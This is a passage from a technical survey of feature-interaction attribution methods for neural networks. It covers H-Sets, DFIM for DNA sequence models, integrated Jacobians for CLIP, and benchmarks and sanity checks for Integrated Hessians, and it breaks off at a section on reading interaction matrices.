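| H-Sets | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| MoXI | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Archipelago | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.35 |

MoXI reveals one image patch at a time, always choosing the patch that raises the model's confidence most. H-Sets did better than the other interaction methods on all four networks. But in a comparison that appears only in the appendix, DeepLIFT did better than H-Sets on two of them. DeepLIFT scores single features by comparing each neuron's activation with its value at a reference input. On the bird photographs, H-Sets had the highest score for every network, between 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.56 to 0.61 for IG.

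H-Sets did less well on a second measure, the correlation between the scores of randomly removed groups of pixels and the resulting change in output. Its average correlation was between 0.01 and 0.25, with large variation. Mehrotra and colleagues write that H-Sets consistently outperformed the other methods on this measure, but their table shows Archipelago ahead for DenseNet on ImageNet, and both Archipelago and CAFO ahead for DenseNet on the bird photographs.

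The method also produced concentrated maps, with a Gini index between 0.89 and 0.98, where 1 means that one pixel has all the importance. The concentration comes largely from the limit on set size, since every feature outside the sets gets zero. Raising the limit for MobileNet on ImageNet from 250 to 5,000 features made the results slightly worse on both measures, with the index falling from 0.99 to 0.85 and the pixel-removal score from 0.42 to 0.37.

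Using more sets added little. With VGG16 on the bird photographs, one set took 15.8 seconds per image and scored 0.66, while five sets took 25.0 seconds and scored 0.65. Leaving out the segmentation made almost no difference on ImageNet for three of the four networks, but on the bird photographs it lowered the score by 0.04 to 0.09 for three of them.

These ablations do not show how much the Hessian contributes. The results depended heavily on the choice of seed and hardly at all on the Hessian threshold, but the ablations did not include a version that starts from the same seeds and fills the sets with the next-highest IG attributions. If that version did as well, the second derivatives would be adding computation without improving the maps.

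H-Sets is slow, taking between 16 and 46 seconds per image, compared with 6 to 14 seconds for Archipelago and less than 0.3 seconds for IG. For someone who wants a map of important pixels, DeepLIFT or IG is a sensible first choice. For finding out how parts of an image interact, a better option is to use the segmentation regions as fixed groups in Integrated Hessians. With 50 regions and 50 points, this takes 2,500 products, and the scores have signs and add up to the output change.

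## Two cases that need no Hessian: discrete sequences and paired encoders

Integrated Hessians measures how one feature's attribution changes as another feature moves smoothly away from its baseline. No real DNA sequence lies halfway between A and C, so Deep Feature Interaction Maps (DFIM) replaces one letter with another and compares the attributions before and after. In models that compare two inputs, such as an image and a caption, the second derivatives across the two inputs are products of first derivatives. Neither method needs a Hessian, so both work on ReLU networks without smoothing.

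### Changing one feature at a time

Greenside and colleagues designed DFIM for networks that predict properties of a DNA sequence, such as whether a protein binds to it. Transcription factors, proteins that regulate genes, bind to short patterns of letters called motifs, often in combination with one another. Biologists want to know which motifs a trained network treats as a combination.

The method computes attributions for the original sequence, changes one source feature i (a letter or a whole motif), and computes the attributions again. The score for a target feature j is

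D(i→j) = φ_j(x) − φ_j(x⁽ⁱ⁾),

where x⁽ⁱ⁾ is the sequence with the source changed. A positive score means that the original source raises the target's attribution. Each changed sequence gives the scores for every target at once, and repeating the procedure with other sources fills in the map. If the model only adds up separate effects, the IG attribution φ_j depends on x_j alone, so every score is zero.

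Kundaje Lab's *DFIM*, the code repository for the method, accepts any attribution method in the DeepLIFT software package, including DeepLIFT itself and gradient × input. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), the paper on DeepLIFT, compared such methods on simulated DNA with up to three copies of each motif. Repeated motifs are a case where the choice matters. Suppose that any one of three copies is enough for the full output, as in

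f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

at (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline. IG gives each copy 1/3. Removing one copy raises the attributions of the other two to 1/2, so the score is −1/6, which correctly shows redundancy. The gradient is zero both before and after the removal, so gradient × input gives a score of 0.

### How the score relates to Integrated Hessians

If the change resets the source to its baseline and φ_j is smooth, the score is an integral of a derivative:

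D(i→j) = ∫ ∂φ_j/∂x_i dx_i, from x'_i to x_i,

with all other features fixed at their input values. Integrated Hessians integrates the same derivative while all features move together. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, φ₂ is x₁x₂/2, and its slope in x₁ is x₂/2. DFIM keeps x₂ at 1, so the score is 1/2. On the straight line, x₂ averages only 1/2, which is why Integrated Hessians gives 1/4.

A finite difference also registers jumps, where a derivative does not exist. For ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at (2, 1) with a zero baseline, Integrated Hessians gave a mixed term of 0 because the path misses the kink. DFIM with IG inside needs the attributions at three inputs:

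| Input | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), the original | 2 | −1 |
| (0, 1), with x₁ reset | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0), with x₂ reset | 2 | 0 |

Resetting x₁ changes the attribution of x₂ from −1 to 0, so D(1→2) is −1. Resetting x₂ leaves the attribution of x₁ at 2, so D(2→1) is 0. The map is therefore not symmetric, and an analyst who computes only one direction could miss the interaction. The asymmetry comes from how IG divides the output at the three inputs. It doesn't mean that x₁ acts on x₂ inside the model, which subtracts one from the other.

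The two scores add up to −1, the pure joint effect of the pair. The sum equals the joint effect for any function of two features if the attributions satisfy completeness and the change resets each source to its baseline. The attributions at the original input add up to f(x) − f(x'), and the two attributions that remain after the resets are the effects of each feature alone. Subtracting these two effects from f(x) − f(x') leaves the joint effect.

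With more features, the scores no longer have a useful sum. For x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), IG gives each feature 1/3, and resetting any other feature reduces this to 0. The first feature thus has two scores of 1/3, which sum to twice its attribution. This happens because DFIM changes the source only while every other feature is present.

The meta-attributions of Baniecki and colleagues correct this by averaging the same difference over different sets of remaining features. In the example, resetting x₂ lowers the first attribution by 1/3 if x₃ is present and by 0 if x₃ is absent. The average is 1/6, and the averages for x₂ and x₃ add up to 1/3. When IG is the underlying attribution method, this gives the one-directional parts of Sum of Powers described earlier. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, so Baniecki and colleagues compute the average exactly for fewer than about 20 features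 and recommend sampling for more.

The effects in the two directions can also differ in sign. In a medical prompt to the language model Gemma 3, the word "embolism" raised the attribution of "pulmonary", but "pulmonary" lowered the attribution of "embolism". A symmetric score would have merged these two effects into one number.

### Alternative letters, cost and significance

Every letter of DNA has three alternatives, and the chosen replacement acts as a second baseline. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), changing x₁ to 0 lowers the attribution of x₂ from 1/2 to 0, giving a score of +1/2, while changing x₁ to 2 raises the attribution to 1, giving a score of −1/2. Similarly, a new letter can weaken a motif, leave it intact or strengthen it. For single letters, it seems best to keep the three scores separate, because if only one alternative destroys a binding site, averaging would cut its score to a third.

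A ten-letter motif has more than a million possible replacements, so the analyst has to choose among them. Ullah and Ben-Hur (2021), in *A self-attention model for inferring cooperativity between regulatory features*, implemented their own version of the score using IG and chose the replacement according to how common G and C are in the sequence. A single random replacement could create another motif, so averaging over several is safer.

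A sequence of 1,000 letters has 3,000 possible single-letter changes, so a full map takes 3,001 attributions, including one for the original. Each attribution takes one forward and one backward pass with DeepLIFT or gradient × input. IG with 50 interpolation points takes 150,050 gradients in total. Changing letters two at a time and recording only the model's output would take almost 4.5 million evaluations, because each of the 499,500 pairs has nine combinations of new letters. Integrated Hessians would need 50,000 Hessian-vector products with each letter as a group. Most studies need far less computation. For example, testing ten candidate motifs takes only 11 attributions if each motif has one replacement.

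To judge which scores are large, the Kundaje Lab's code repeats the procedure on shuffled sequences and computes p-values from the two sets of scores. But shuffling also destroys the motifs, so a pair may stand out partly because only the real sequences contain them. Ullah and Ben-Hur reduce this problem. When a network has several outputs, they shuffle the sequences in a way that preserves the frequencies of neighbouring letters, then insert motifs at random. When it has only two classes, they use the negative examples as the background. They compare the scores with a rank test and correct the p-values for the number of pairs. Even then, a small p-value is evidence only about the network's behaviour, and the motifs may not interact biologically.

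### Tests on simulated and real DNA

Greenside and colleagues found that DFIM recovered interactions they had built into simulated sequences. Ullah and Ben-Hur created a similar dataset of 120,000 random sequences. The 40,000 positive examples contained motifs of two transcription factors, SIX5 and ELF1, while each of the 80,000 negative examples contained only one of the two. Motifs of two other factors appeared at random in both classes. The network classified the test sequences perfectly.

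A network can require both motifs for a positive prediction without any interaction in its logit. If the logit is 20 times the total number of SIX5 and ELF1 motifs, minus 30, it equals 10 when a sequence has one of each and −10 when it has only one motif. Because this function is additive, DFIM applied to the logit would correctly show no interaction. Finding the built-in pair is good evidence that the method works, but failing to find it would not prove the method wrong.

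On real DNA, Greenside and colleagues reported synergy between the motifs of GATA1 and TAL1, two factors known to bind together. In yeast, they found interactions involving the letters next to the core motif of the factor Cbf1. They also found interactions between genetic variants and nearby motifs, and checked these against variants known to affect binding.

Ullah and Ben-Hur compared their version of DFIM with SATORI, a method that finds interacting motifs from a network's attention weights. Their GATA–TAL1 data contained 105,134 sequences, and the network reached an AUC of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SATORI also found 12 of the 15 top interactions from DFIM in these data, 14 of 15 in human promoters (the regions where genes begin), and all 15 in the plant *Arabidopsis*. This agreement makes it less likely that the top pairs are artefacts of either method, but both methods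 explained the same networks, so a false pattern a network had learned could appear in both lists.

A later benchmark was less favourable to DFIM. In *A comprehensive evaluation of self-attention for detecting regulatory feature interactions* (Jabeen and Ben-Hur, 2026), SATORI was more accurate than DFIM when training included a penalty that concentrated the attention weights on fewer positions. The benchmark used 60,000 simulated sequences of 300 letters for each of three levels of difficulty, with 40, 60 or 80 interacting motif pairs. Positive sequences contained three pairs, with the two motifs of a pair 8 to 15 letters apart. Negative sequences contained one to three motifs at least 40 letters apart.

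The task was hard for every method. In the data with 60 pairs, a basic SATORI model had an F1-score of 0.33, where 1 means finding all the true pairs and no false ones. This may be partly because positive sequences contained six inserted motifs and negative ones at most three, so a network could do well by counting motifs without learning the pairs. All the methods also had to match the network's filters to known motifs, which is another source of error.

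SATORI was 8 to 20 times faster than DFIM in the 2021 study and over 100 times faster on the deeper network in the benchmark. Jabeen and Ben-Hur could not run DFIM on their deeper models for human promoters because it took too long. They used the 2021 code, which runs DFIM with IG, and a version with DeepLIFT would need far fewer passes. However, SATORI works only on networks that have a self-attention layer after their motif filters, so DFIM remains useful for existing networks without one.

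### Integrated Jacobians for paired encoders

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, measures how well a caption fits an image. One encoder turns the image a into a list of numbers g(a), called an embedding, and another turns the caption b into an embedding h(b) of the same length. The similarity is their inner product,

f(a, b) = Σ_k g_k(a) h_k(b).

Single-feature attributions can show that "dog" or a certain region matters, but not that the word matches the region. To score such matches, Moeller and colleagues choose a reference for each input, a black image r_a and a caption of padding tokens r_b, and start from the four-term difference

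f(a, b) − f(r_a, b) − f(a, r_b) + f(r_a, r_b).

This is the pure joint effect of the two inputs, with the whole image and the whole caption as the two features. It equals the double integral of the mixed derivatives of f as the image moves from r_a to a and the caption from r_b to b. The image encoder never sees the caption, and the caption encoder never sees the image. Each mixed derivative is therefore a sum of products,

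∂²f/∂x_i∂y_j = Σ_k ∂g_k/∂x_i (x) × ∂h_k/∂y_j (y),

where x and y are points on the two paths. One factor depends only on x and the other only on y, so the double integral splits into two single ones:

J^a_ki = ∫₀¹ ∂g_k/∂x_i (r_a + α(a − r_a)) dα,

and J^b_kj in the same way for the caption. The matrix of all first derivatives of an encoder is its Jacobian, so these averages are called integrated Jacobians. The score for image feature i and caption feature j is

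A_ij = (a − r_a)_i (b − r_b)_j Σ_k J^a_ki J^b_kj.

The scores add up exactly to the four-term difference, apart from numerical error. To see this, factor the difference as

Σ_k [g_k(a) − g_k(r_a)] × [h_k(b) − h_k(r_b)].

Each bracket is the change in one embedding coordinate, which by the completeness of IG equals the sum of that coordinate's attributions. Multiplying the two sums gives all the A_ij. If either encoder took both inputs, the mixed derivative would contain further terms and the integrals would not separate.

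For f(a, b) = ab, where a and b are single numbers equal to 1 and both references are zero, integrated Jacobians give a score of 1, while the mixed term in Integrated Hessians is 1/4. Integrated Jacobians vary the two inputs independently and have no self terms, so they assign the whole joint effect to pairs with one feature from each input.

The sum equals the similarity only if the three terms with references cancel or are close to zero. *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (2023), an earlier version for models that compare two texts with the same encoder, used references that have zero similarity with every input. In its example, with 500 interpolation points, the scores summed to within about 0.001 of the similarity, which was 0.82. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) explains that this exact version requires fine-tuning the model. A standard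 model with cosine similarity cannot meet the condition, since the similarity of the reference with itself is always 1. The survey reports that approximate scores from unmodified models correlate well with the exact ones. Evaluating the three reference terms takes little compute, so an analyst can report them alongside the scores.

Most of the computation goes into the Jacobian, which takes one backward pass per embedding coordinate at every interpolation point. With 512 coordinates and 50 points, that is 25,600 passes per encoder. Scoring only one word takes fewer passes. Forward differentiation gives the word's contribution w_k to each caption coordinate with one pass per point. Applying IG to the single number Σ_k w_k g_k(a) then gives the word's score with every part of the image, again with one pass per point.

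### What the scores found in CLIP

Moeller and colleagues saved computation by explaining intermediate representations near the end of each encoder instead of the raw pixels and words. They summed the scores to get one number for each word and image patch. By those late layers, however, the encoder has mixed information between positions, so a patch's score may partly reflect its surroundings.

They tested whether the scores for an object's name pointed to that object. On about 3,500 image–caption pairs from Coco, a collection of everyday photographs with a box around each object, the results for an OpenAI model were:

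| Method | Top patch inside the box | Median share of positive score inside the box |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Jacobians | 79.0% | 72.3% |
| Interaction-CAM | 54.6% | 38.6% |
| Product of hidden embeddings | 38.1% | 29.8% |
| InteractionLIME | 34.9% | 27.9% |
| Product of output embeddings | 21.4% | 18.1% |

Interaction-CAM is the special case of integrated Jacobians with one interpolation point and references set to zero, so its lower scores suggest that integration is worth the extra computation. InteractionLIME fits a simpler model to the similarities of randomly masked inputs. It was slightly better than integrated Jacobians at finding important words in one of the two models tested, but much worse at finding important image patches.

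The scores also differed between models. For a model trained on the public LAION data, the median share inside the box rose from 49.4% to 71.1% after fine-tuning on Coco. Before fine-tuning, the average share was 92% for sheep and 7% for snowboards. A low share can result from a failure of either the model or the explanation, but the improvement after fine-tuning suggests that the model was at least part of the problem.

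When an image and caption contained two objects, the score between a word and the object it named was positive in 97.1% of cases, and the score between a word and the other object was negative in 65.6%. Mismatches therefore often lower CLIP's similarity score rather than having no effect. The researchers also replaced an object in 100 COCO captions with a plausible wrong one. The similarity fell in 95.2% of cases, and so did the score between the object's name and its box. With captions generated from templates, the figures were 89.1% and 74.1%.

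For each of three models, they then examined about 200 failures, where less than a fifth of the score was inside the box. About half involved scenes whose objects usually appear together, such as bathrooms or baseball fields. Training on captions does little to teach a model to tell such objects apart.

### A comparison with human gaze

*Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* applies the same scores to a classic experiment on language. In 1999, Altmann and Kamide showed people a scene with a boy, a cake and several toys. When people heard "the boy will eat", they tended to look at the cake before hearing the word "cake". After "the boy will move", they did not single it out, because the boy could move any of the objects.

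The new study used the original 18 images, each with both kinds of sentence, and four CLIP models. It summed the scores of all the words up to each point in the sentence, which is possible because CLIP's caption encoder uses only earlier words when it processes a word. The study set negative scores to zero and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. Its measure was the target object's score minus the average score of the other objects.

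Before the sentence named the object, a verb like "eat" gave the target an advantage of 0.27 over a verb like "move" (p < 0.001), and this advantage was significant in each of the four models. Once the sentence named the object, the advantage fell to 0.03 and was no longer significant. A comparison that used only the caption encoder and the names of the objects showed a much weaker, non-significant trend.

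The study reproduces the pattern of the human results but does not fit the scores to recorded eye movements. It also varied only the verb, so the effect may be a learned association between "eat" and "cake" rather than a prediction from the whole sentence. The researchers note that the original experiment has the same limitation. They excluded a fifth model because it gave the target negative scores from the verb onwards, and they chose the treatment of negative scores that worked best. With only 18 images, such choices can make an effect look stronger than it is.

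### Only pairs across the two inputs

Integrated Jacobians score pairs made up of a word and an image patch, but not pairs of words or pairs of patches. For example, let the image encoder be g(a) = ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1) and the caption encoder be h(b) = 2b, where the output is their product, all inputs equal 1, and the references are zero. Each image feature gets a score of 1 with the caption, and the scores add up to the output of 2. Removing a₁ reduces the output to 0, rather than halving it as the scores suggest, because the two image features work only together. The scores divide the effect of this interaction between the two features but don't show that the interaction exists.

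Independent tests show both the strength and the cost of this restriction. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, arranged four images in a grid and wrote captions that named one to four of the objects. They measured how much of the total score had the right sign, positive for a word with its own image and negative for a word with another:

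| Method | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Jacobians | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP with Shapley interactions | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

Random scores would give 0.25. FIxLIP is their own method, and the last two rows are single-feature attributions, which cannot match words to images. Integrated Jacobians did best with two or more objects. In the 2026 tests by Baniecki and colleagues, on a CLIP model with smaller patches, integrated Jacobians scored 0.71 to 0.86. Meta-attributions scored 0.84 to 0.90. They remove words and record how the image attributions change, much as DFIM does with letters.

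The 2025 study used each explanation to choose which words and patches to keep from 1,000 Coco examples. The sets that integrated Jacobians ranked as most and least similar did not match the model's outputs well. The researchers think this is because the method omits single-feature effects and interactions within each input. That would also explain why the method did well in Moeller and colleagues' own removal tests, which changed one input and left the other intact.

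FIxLIP includes the missing terms by fitting scores for all single features and pairs to the similarities of masked inputs. Because the encoders are independent, every image embedding can be multiplied by every caption embedding, so encoding 1,000 masked images and 1,000 masked captions gives a million similarities. This made the model evaluations over 20 times faster. One can also hold the caption fixed and apply Integrated Hessians to the image alone, which scores pairs of patches but again requires a Hessian and a smooth encoder.

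## Testing whether the scores match the model

Integrated Hessians satisfies completeness by construction, so a correct total is little evidence that the individual pair scores are right. Sarpong and Commey similarly point out that feature attribution methods that satisfy completeness pass a completeness test trivially. A useful test compares the scores with interactions known independently, such as ones a researcher built into the training data.

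### Why deleting two features does not test their interaction

A common test for feature attributions deletes the highest-scoring features and measures how far the prediction drops. It seems natural to do the same with pairs, but Janizek and colleagues show why this fails, using the function

f = x₁ + x₂ + 0.1·x₃x₄

at (1, 1, 1, 1), where the output is 2.1. Only x₃ and x₄ interact. If deleting a feature means setting it to 0, deleting x₁ and x₂ lowers the output by 2, while deleting x₃ and x₄ lowers it by only 0.1. The test would therefore favour a method that ranked the wrong pair first.

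Let D_i be the drop from deleting feature i alone, D_ij the drop from deleting both features, and δ_ij the four-point difference with all other features at their input values. Then

D_ij = D_i + D_j − δ_ij.

For the first pair this gives 2 = 1 + 1 − 0, and for the second 0.1 = 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.1. The interaction is subtracted, so a positive interaction makes the joint drop smaller than the sum of the two single drops. Isolating the interaction requires all three drops. The pixel-removal test that Mehrotra and colleagues used for H-Sets measures only the joint drop, so it can show that the highlighted pixels matter but not that they interact.

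### Remove and retrain

The original remove-and-retrain benchmark was also designed for single features. It deletes the top-ranked features from every example, retrains the network on the altered data and measures how much performance drops. Janizek and colleagues adapted it to pairs by damaging interactions in the labels instead of deleting features from the inputs.

The earlier comparison of four baselines used the product version of this test, with ten standard normal features and 20 of the 45 possible pairs in the label. The full benchmark repeats it with five kinds of term: tanh(x_i + x_j), cos(x_i + x_j), x_i x_j, max(x_i, x_j) and min(x_i, x_j). The 20 terms have random weights that add up to 1. A ReLU network with three layers of 64 units explained over 99% of the variance in the label.

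Each method ranked the pairs for every example, and the researchers removed them in that order by multiplying their terms by standard normal noise. For instance, if the label is 0.5g(x₁, x₂) + 0.3g(x₁, x₃) and the top pair is x₁ and x₂, the new label is

ε × 0.5g(x₁, x₂) + 0.3g(x₁, x₃).

Removing a pair adds the noise ε only if that pair is in the label. No network can predict this noise, so the error rises fastest when a method ranks the largest terms first. After each removal, the researchers retrained the network five times and averaged its error on held-out data.

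For all five functions, the error rose faster with Integrated Hessians than with ArchDetect, Neural Interaction Detection, Contextual Decomposition or the input Hessian. It rose about as fast with Integrated Hessians as with the Shapley interaction index and the Shapley-Taylor index, which the researchers estimated by sampling. Neural Interaction Detection was at a disadvantage because it gives one ranking for the whole data set, and rankings tailored to each example do better on this test.

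The test does not fully separate interactions from single-feature effects, because the noise multiplies the whole term. With standard normal features, single-feature effects make up about 90% of the variance of tanh(x_i + x_j), 85% for the maximum and minimum, and 40% for the cosine. Only the product has no single-feature effects, so its results are the most convincing. Integrated Hessians did better than the methods that need less computation there too, but its advantage over the input Hessian may simply be because the input Hessian returns the weight a for a term a·x_i x_j, while the noise depends on a·x_i x_j. Multiplying the input Hessian by the two features' distances from a zero baseline might have removed this advantage.

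The networks were also small, the features were independent, and the target functions were mostly smooth, with no joint effects of three or more features. A network trained on text or images meets none of these conditions. The test uses only the ranking of the pairs, so halving every mixed term would not change the result. The test therefore cannot help choose between ways of dividing a joint effect.

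### Randomization checks

Scores can look plausible even if they depend more on the input than on what the network has learned. To rule this out, Janizek and colleagues used two checks that Adebayo and colleagues had proposed for feature attributions in 2018. They trained a tanh network with two hidden layers to predict a weighted sum of all ten pairwise products of five features. They then compared its ranking of the pairs with the rankings from a network with random weights and from a network trained on shuffled labels. The rank correlation was 0 in both cases; identical rankings would give 1.

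Passing these checks shows that the scores depend on the relationship the network learned, but not that they describe it correctly. A program that mixed up the names of two features would also pass. The input Hessian would probably pass too, even though it misses interactions in saturated networks.

Anyone who repeats the checks should keep the signs of the scores. Every mixed term contains the factor Δ_iΔ_j, which is the same for the trained and the random network, so absolute scores for one input can be correlated even if the networks have nothing in common. They should also average over many inputs and several random networks, because with only ten pairs, the correlation between two unrelated rankings typically differs from zero by about 0.3.

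### Languages with known rules

Besides testing different baselines, Jumelet and Zuidema compared Integrated Hessians with other methods. They trained small recurrent networks on the languages of identical symbols and nested brackets described above, and on a language of palindromes, where each symbol in the first half must match its mirror image in the second.

Their English model was RoBERTa, a transformer. They kept sentences to at most 14 tokens so that they could compute the Shapley indices exactly.

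The scale is the same as before, with 1 as a perfect score and about 0.5 as chance. Each column uses the baseline that worked best for Integrated Hessians:

| Method | Identical symbols (valid strings) | Brackets (other type) | Palindromes (valid strings) | English (zero vector) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
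| Shapley interaction index | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Joint drop | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Archipelago | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.44 | – |

Integrated Hessians and Archipelago each had a perfect score on the first language with a suitable baseline (corrupted strings, for Archipelago), so Jumelet and Zuidema's conclusion that both methods consistently fail to find the correct interactions is too strong. But Integrated Hessians did clearly worse than the Shapley indices on everything else, even with its best baselines. A likely reason is that, unlike the Shapley indices, it depends on the network's behavior at points between symbols, which training does not constrain.

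The joint drop, which is the D_ij of the deletion test, gets perfect scores on the bracket language, and these are consistent with the argument above. Replacing any one bracket with the other type makes a string invalid, so the single drop is the same for every bracket. The joint drop therefore differs between pairs only because of the interaction. This reasoning does not carry over to English, because the words in a sentence are not equally important.

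No method scored close to 1 in English, and results on the artificial languages predicted little about results on the transformer. The zero vector, for example, was a poor baseline for the artificial languages but gave some of the best results in English. Jumelet and Zuidema call this the attribution generalisation problem, and it is a good reason to test a method on the model one wants to explain.

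### Annotated text and images

Tsang and colleagues benchmarked Archipelago using synthetic functions and human annotations. They first used four functions of 40 features, with every feature set to 1 in the input and −1 in the baseline. On the first function, a sum of products and single features, Integrated Hessians perfectly separated interacting from non-interacting pairs (an AUC of 1.0). ArchDetect, both Shapley indices and a classical analysis of variance did too, so this function was too easy to show any difference between the methods.

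The other three functions jump from −1 to 1 when certain features have particular values, so Integrated Hessians does not apply. ArchDetect scored 1.0 on all three, while the remaining methods scored between 0.50 and 0.78. But Tsang and colleagues designed these functions around the two settings that ArchDetect examines, in which the other features are either all at their input values or all at their baselines.

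They then explained the language model BERT on film reviews and compared the scores with people's ratings of the same phrases. The comparison used each method's highest and lowest 10% of scores:

| Method | Correlation with phrase ratings |
|---|---|
| ArchAttribute | 0.84 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.74 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.29 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.13 |

To limit computation, Integrated Hessians and Shapley-Taylor scored only pairs. A similar test checked whether the scores identified the parts of a photograph that belong to the object the network recognized. ArchAttribute had an AUC of 0.92, IG 0.79 and Shapley-Taylor 0.63. Integrated Hessians was not applicable to this ReLU network.

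IG did far better than both interaction methods, even though it does not measure interactions. This suggests that the ratings reflect a phrase's total contribution, which is what ArchAttribute measures. The low correlation is therefore hardly evidence that Integrated Hessians misdescribes BERT's interactions.

### Later tests, including a tabular transformer

Gao and Sun's *Beyond Interaction Scores* (2026) has the best recent result for Integrated Hessians. They generated 10,000 rows of data from each of 12 functions with known interactions, fitted SoftPlus networks and repeated the experiment with 32 random seeds. Integrated Hessians placed 94% of the true pairs in the top 15, compared with 67% for Neural Interaction Detection on the same networks. Their own method, LENS, found 95% using only the networks' predictions. For each pair, it varies the two features over a grid, averages the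 predictions over the other features, and subtracts the two main effects. These rankings describe a whole model, so they are only indirect evidence about scores for single predictions.

Even a good ranking doesn't show where the real interactions end, because a fitted network has some curvature between nearly all its features. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found in *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* that interaction scores tend to be higher for two features that matter individually than for two random ones, even when neither pair interacts. Integrated Hessians gives an exactly additive function mixed terms of zero, so with this method the bias must come from the fitted network. Such a network approximates curved single-feature effects with units that combine several features, and the leftover curvature is probably largest between features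 with large weights.

Their method, Diamond, corrects for this in two steps. It first subtracts the part of each pair score that can be predicted from the two features' individual scores. It then uses decoys, called knockoffs, to estimate how many of the top pairs are false. The network trains on the real features and one decoy for each. The decoys imitate the correlations between features but carry no additional information about the label. An interaction that involves a decoy must be false, so the number of such pairs near the top indicates how many of the other top pairs are false.

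Chen and colleagues tested Diamond on ten functions, each with 30 features, only ten of which affected the label, and repeated each test 20 times. The average share of false pairs stayed within the 20% target for every type of model, including FT-Transformer, a transformer for tabular data. The share exceeded the target without the first correction. Diamond uses Expected Hessians for neural networks by default, but it also met the target with Integrated Hessians on an ordinary network.

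Another test of Diamond used 7,809 DNA sequences from fruit fly embryos, each described by 36 features. With the transformer, all five top pairs were on a list of known physical interactions, compared with three of five for the ordinary network. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one data set, and the list is incomplete.

When Gao and Sun ran Diamond with its neural network on the same ten functions, an average of 10% of the pairs it reported were false, but it found only 29% of the true pairs. On additive data with 50 features, where every reported interaction is false, Diamond reported at least one interaction in 65% of runs. Even corrected scores can therefore produce convincing false pairs when the data contain no real interactions.

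Correlated features cause a different error. Gao and Sun created data in which two features interact and two others are noisy copies of them, with a correlation of 0.9. LENS reported two pairs involving copies alongside the true pair in 19 of 20 runs with boosted decision trees, but reported only the true pair in 56 of 60 runs with neural networks. The features in the extra pairs don't interact in the data, but the trees did use those pairs.

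An experiment can separate the explanation method's errors from the model's. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) first uses the true function itself as the model, so any error comes from the explanation method. It then repeats the test on models fitted to noisy samples, where further errors can come from what the model learned. The same order works well for testing one's own model.

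### A test for one's own model

Suppose a network predicts a number from a table of measurements.

1. Run the code on a formula such as f = c·x_i x_j plus some single-feature terms. The mixed term must equal cΔ_iΔ_j/4 at every input, apart from numerical error.
2. Plant an interaction in the real data. Choose two nearly independent features, rescale them to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and add c·x_i x_j to every label. A c of 0.22 standard deviations of the label makes the planted term about 5% of the label's variance.
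3. Retrain the network with the same settings and measure four-point differences on held-out inputs. They should be larger than in the original network by about cΔ_iΔ_j. If they are not, the network has not learned the interaction and the scores should not show it.
4. Compute Integrated Hessians for a few hundred held-out inputs and rank the pairs by their average absolute mixed term. The planted pair should be near the top, and its score at each input should have changed by about cΔ_iΔ_j/4.
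5. Repeat step 4 with another baseline and, for a smoothed ReLU network, with twice the β and more interpolation points. The planted part of the score should change in proportion to Δ_iΔ_j when the baseline changes, and hardly at all when β does.
6. In a fresh copy of the data, add strong curved effects of two single features, such as x_k² + x_l², and retrain. If this pair rises in the ranking, the network has the bias that Chen and colleagues describe.

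For example, if c = 0.2, Δ_i = 1 and Δ_j = 2, the four-point difference should rise by 0.4 and the mixed term by 0.1. Rescaling the features to mean 0 makes their product nearly uncorrelated with either feature, so a method that only detects important features would not find the interaction. With 20 features there are 190 pairs, and a random ranking would put the planted pair in the top five less than 3% of the time. Repeating the test with different pairs and smaller values of c shows how weak an interaction the method can detect.

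For a classifier, one can add the planted term to the fitted model's logits, convert them to probabilities and draw new labels. In text, one can add two rare words to some of the training sentences, the first either A or A′ and the second either B or B′. The label is positive for A with B and for A′ with B′, and negative for the other two pairings, so no single word predicts it. Swapping each word for its alternative gives a natural baseline, like the bracket swap in Jumelet and Zuidema's experiments.

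A method that finds a planted product may still miss the network's other interactions, since some may lie away from the path, so the last comparison uses the original network. For one input, it computes the four-point differences for the 20 highest-ranked pairs and 20 random pairs from the rest, once with all other features at their input values and once with them at the baseline. This takes at most 320 model outputs. The signs and rough order of the differences should match those of the scores. A large difference for a low-ranked pair suggests a missed or cancelled interaction. If the difference changes a lot between the two settings, other features influence the interaction. These comparisons suit scores that have a baseline. For SmoothHess, the error in predicting the output near the input, described earlier, is a better test.

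Training a second network on separate data can show whether an interaction is just an accident of one training run. Gao and Sun did this with models of French motor insurance claims. The interaction between a vehicle's age and its brand was the strongest in the first model, and the second model reproduced 78% of its pattern. The interaction between the vehicle's age and the region ranked fifth, but the second model reproduced only 3% of its pattern. On additive data, checking only that a pair was strong in both models returned false pairs in every run with boosted trees, because the two models had strong but different patterns for the same pair. With Integrated Hessians, one should therefore compare the two networks' signed scores for the same inputs and baseline.

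## Reading and reporting an interaction matrix

Even when the scores are correct, it is easy to misread a positive mixed term as meaning that a pair of features supports the predicted class, or a self term as the effect of a feature on its own.

### Signs, self terms and sizes

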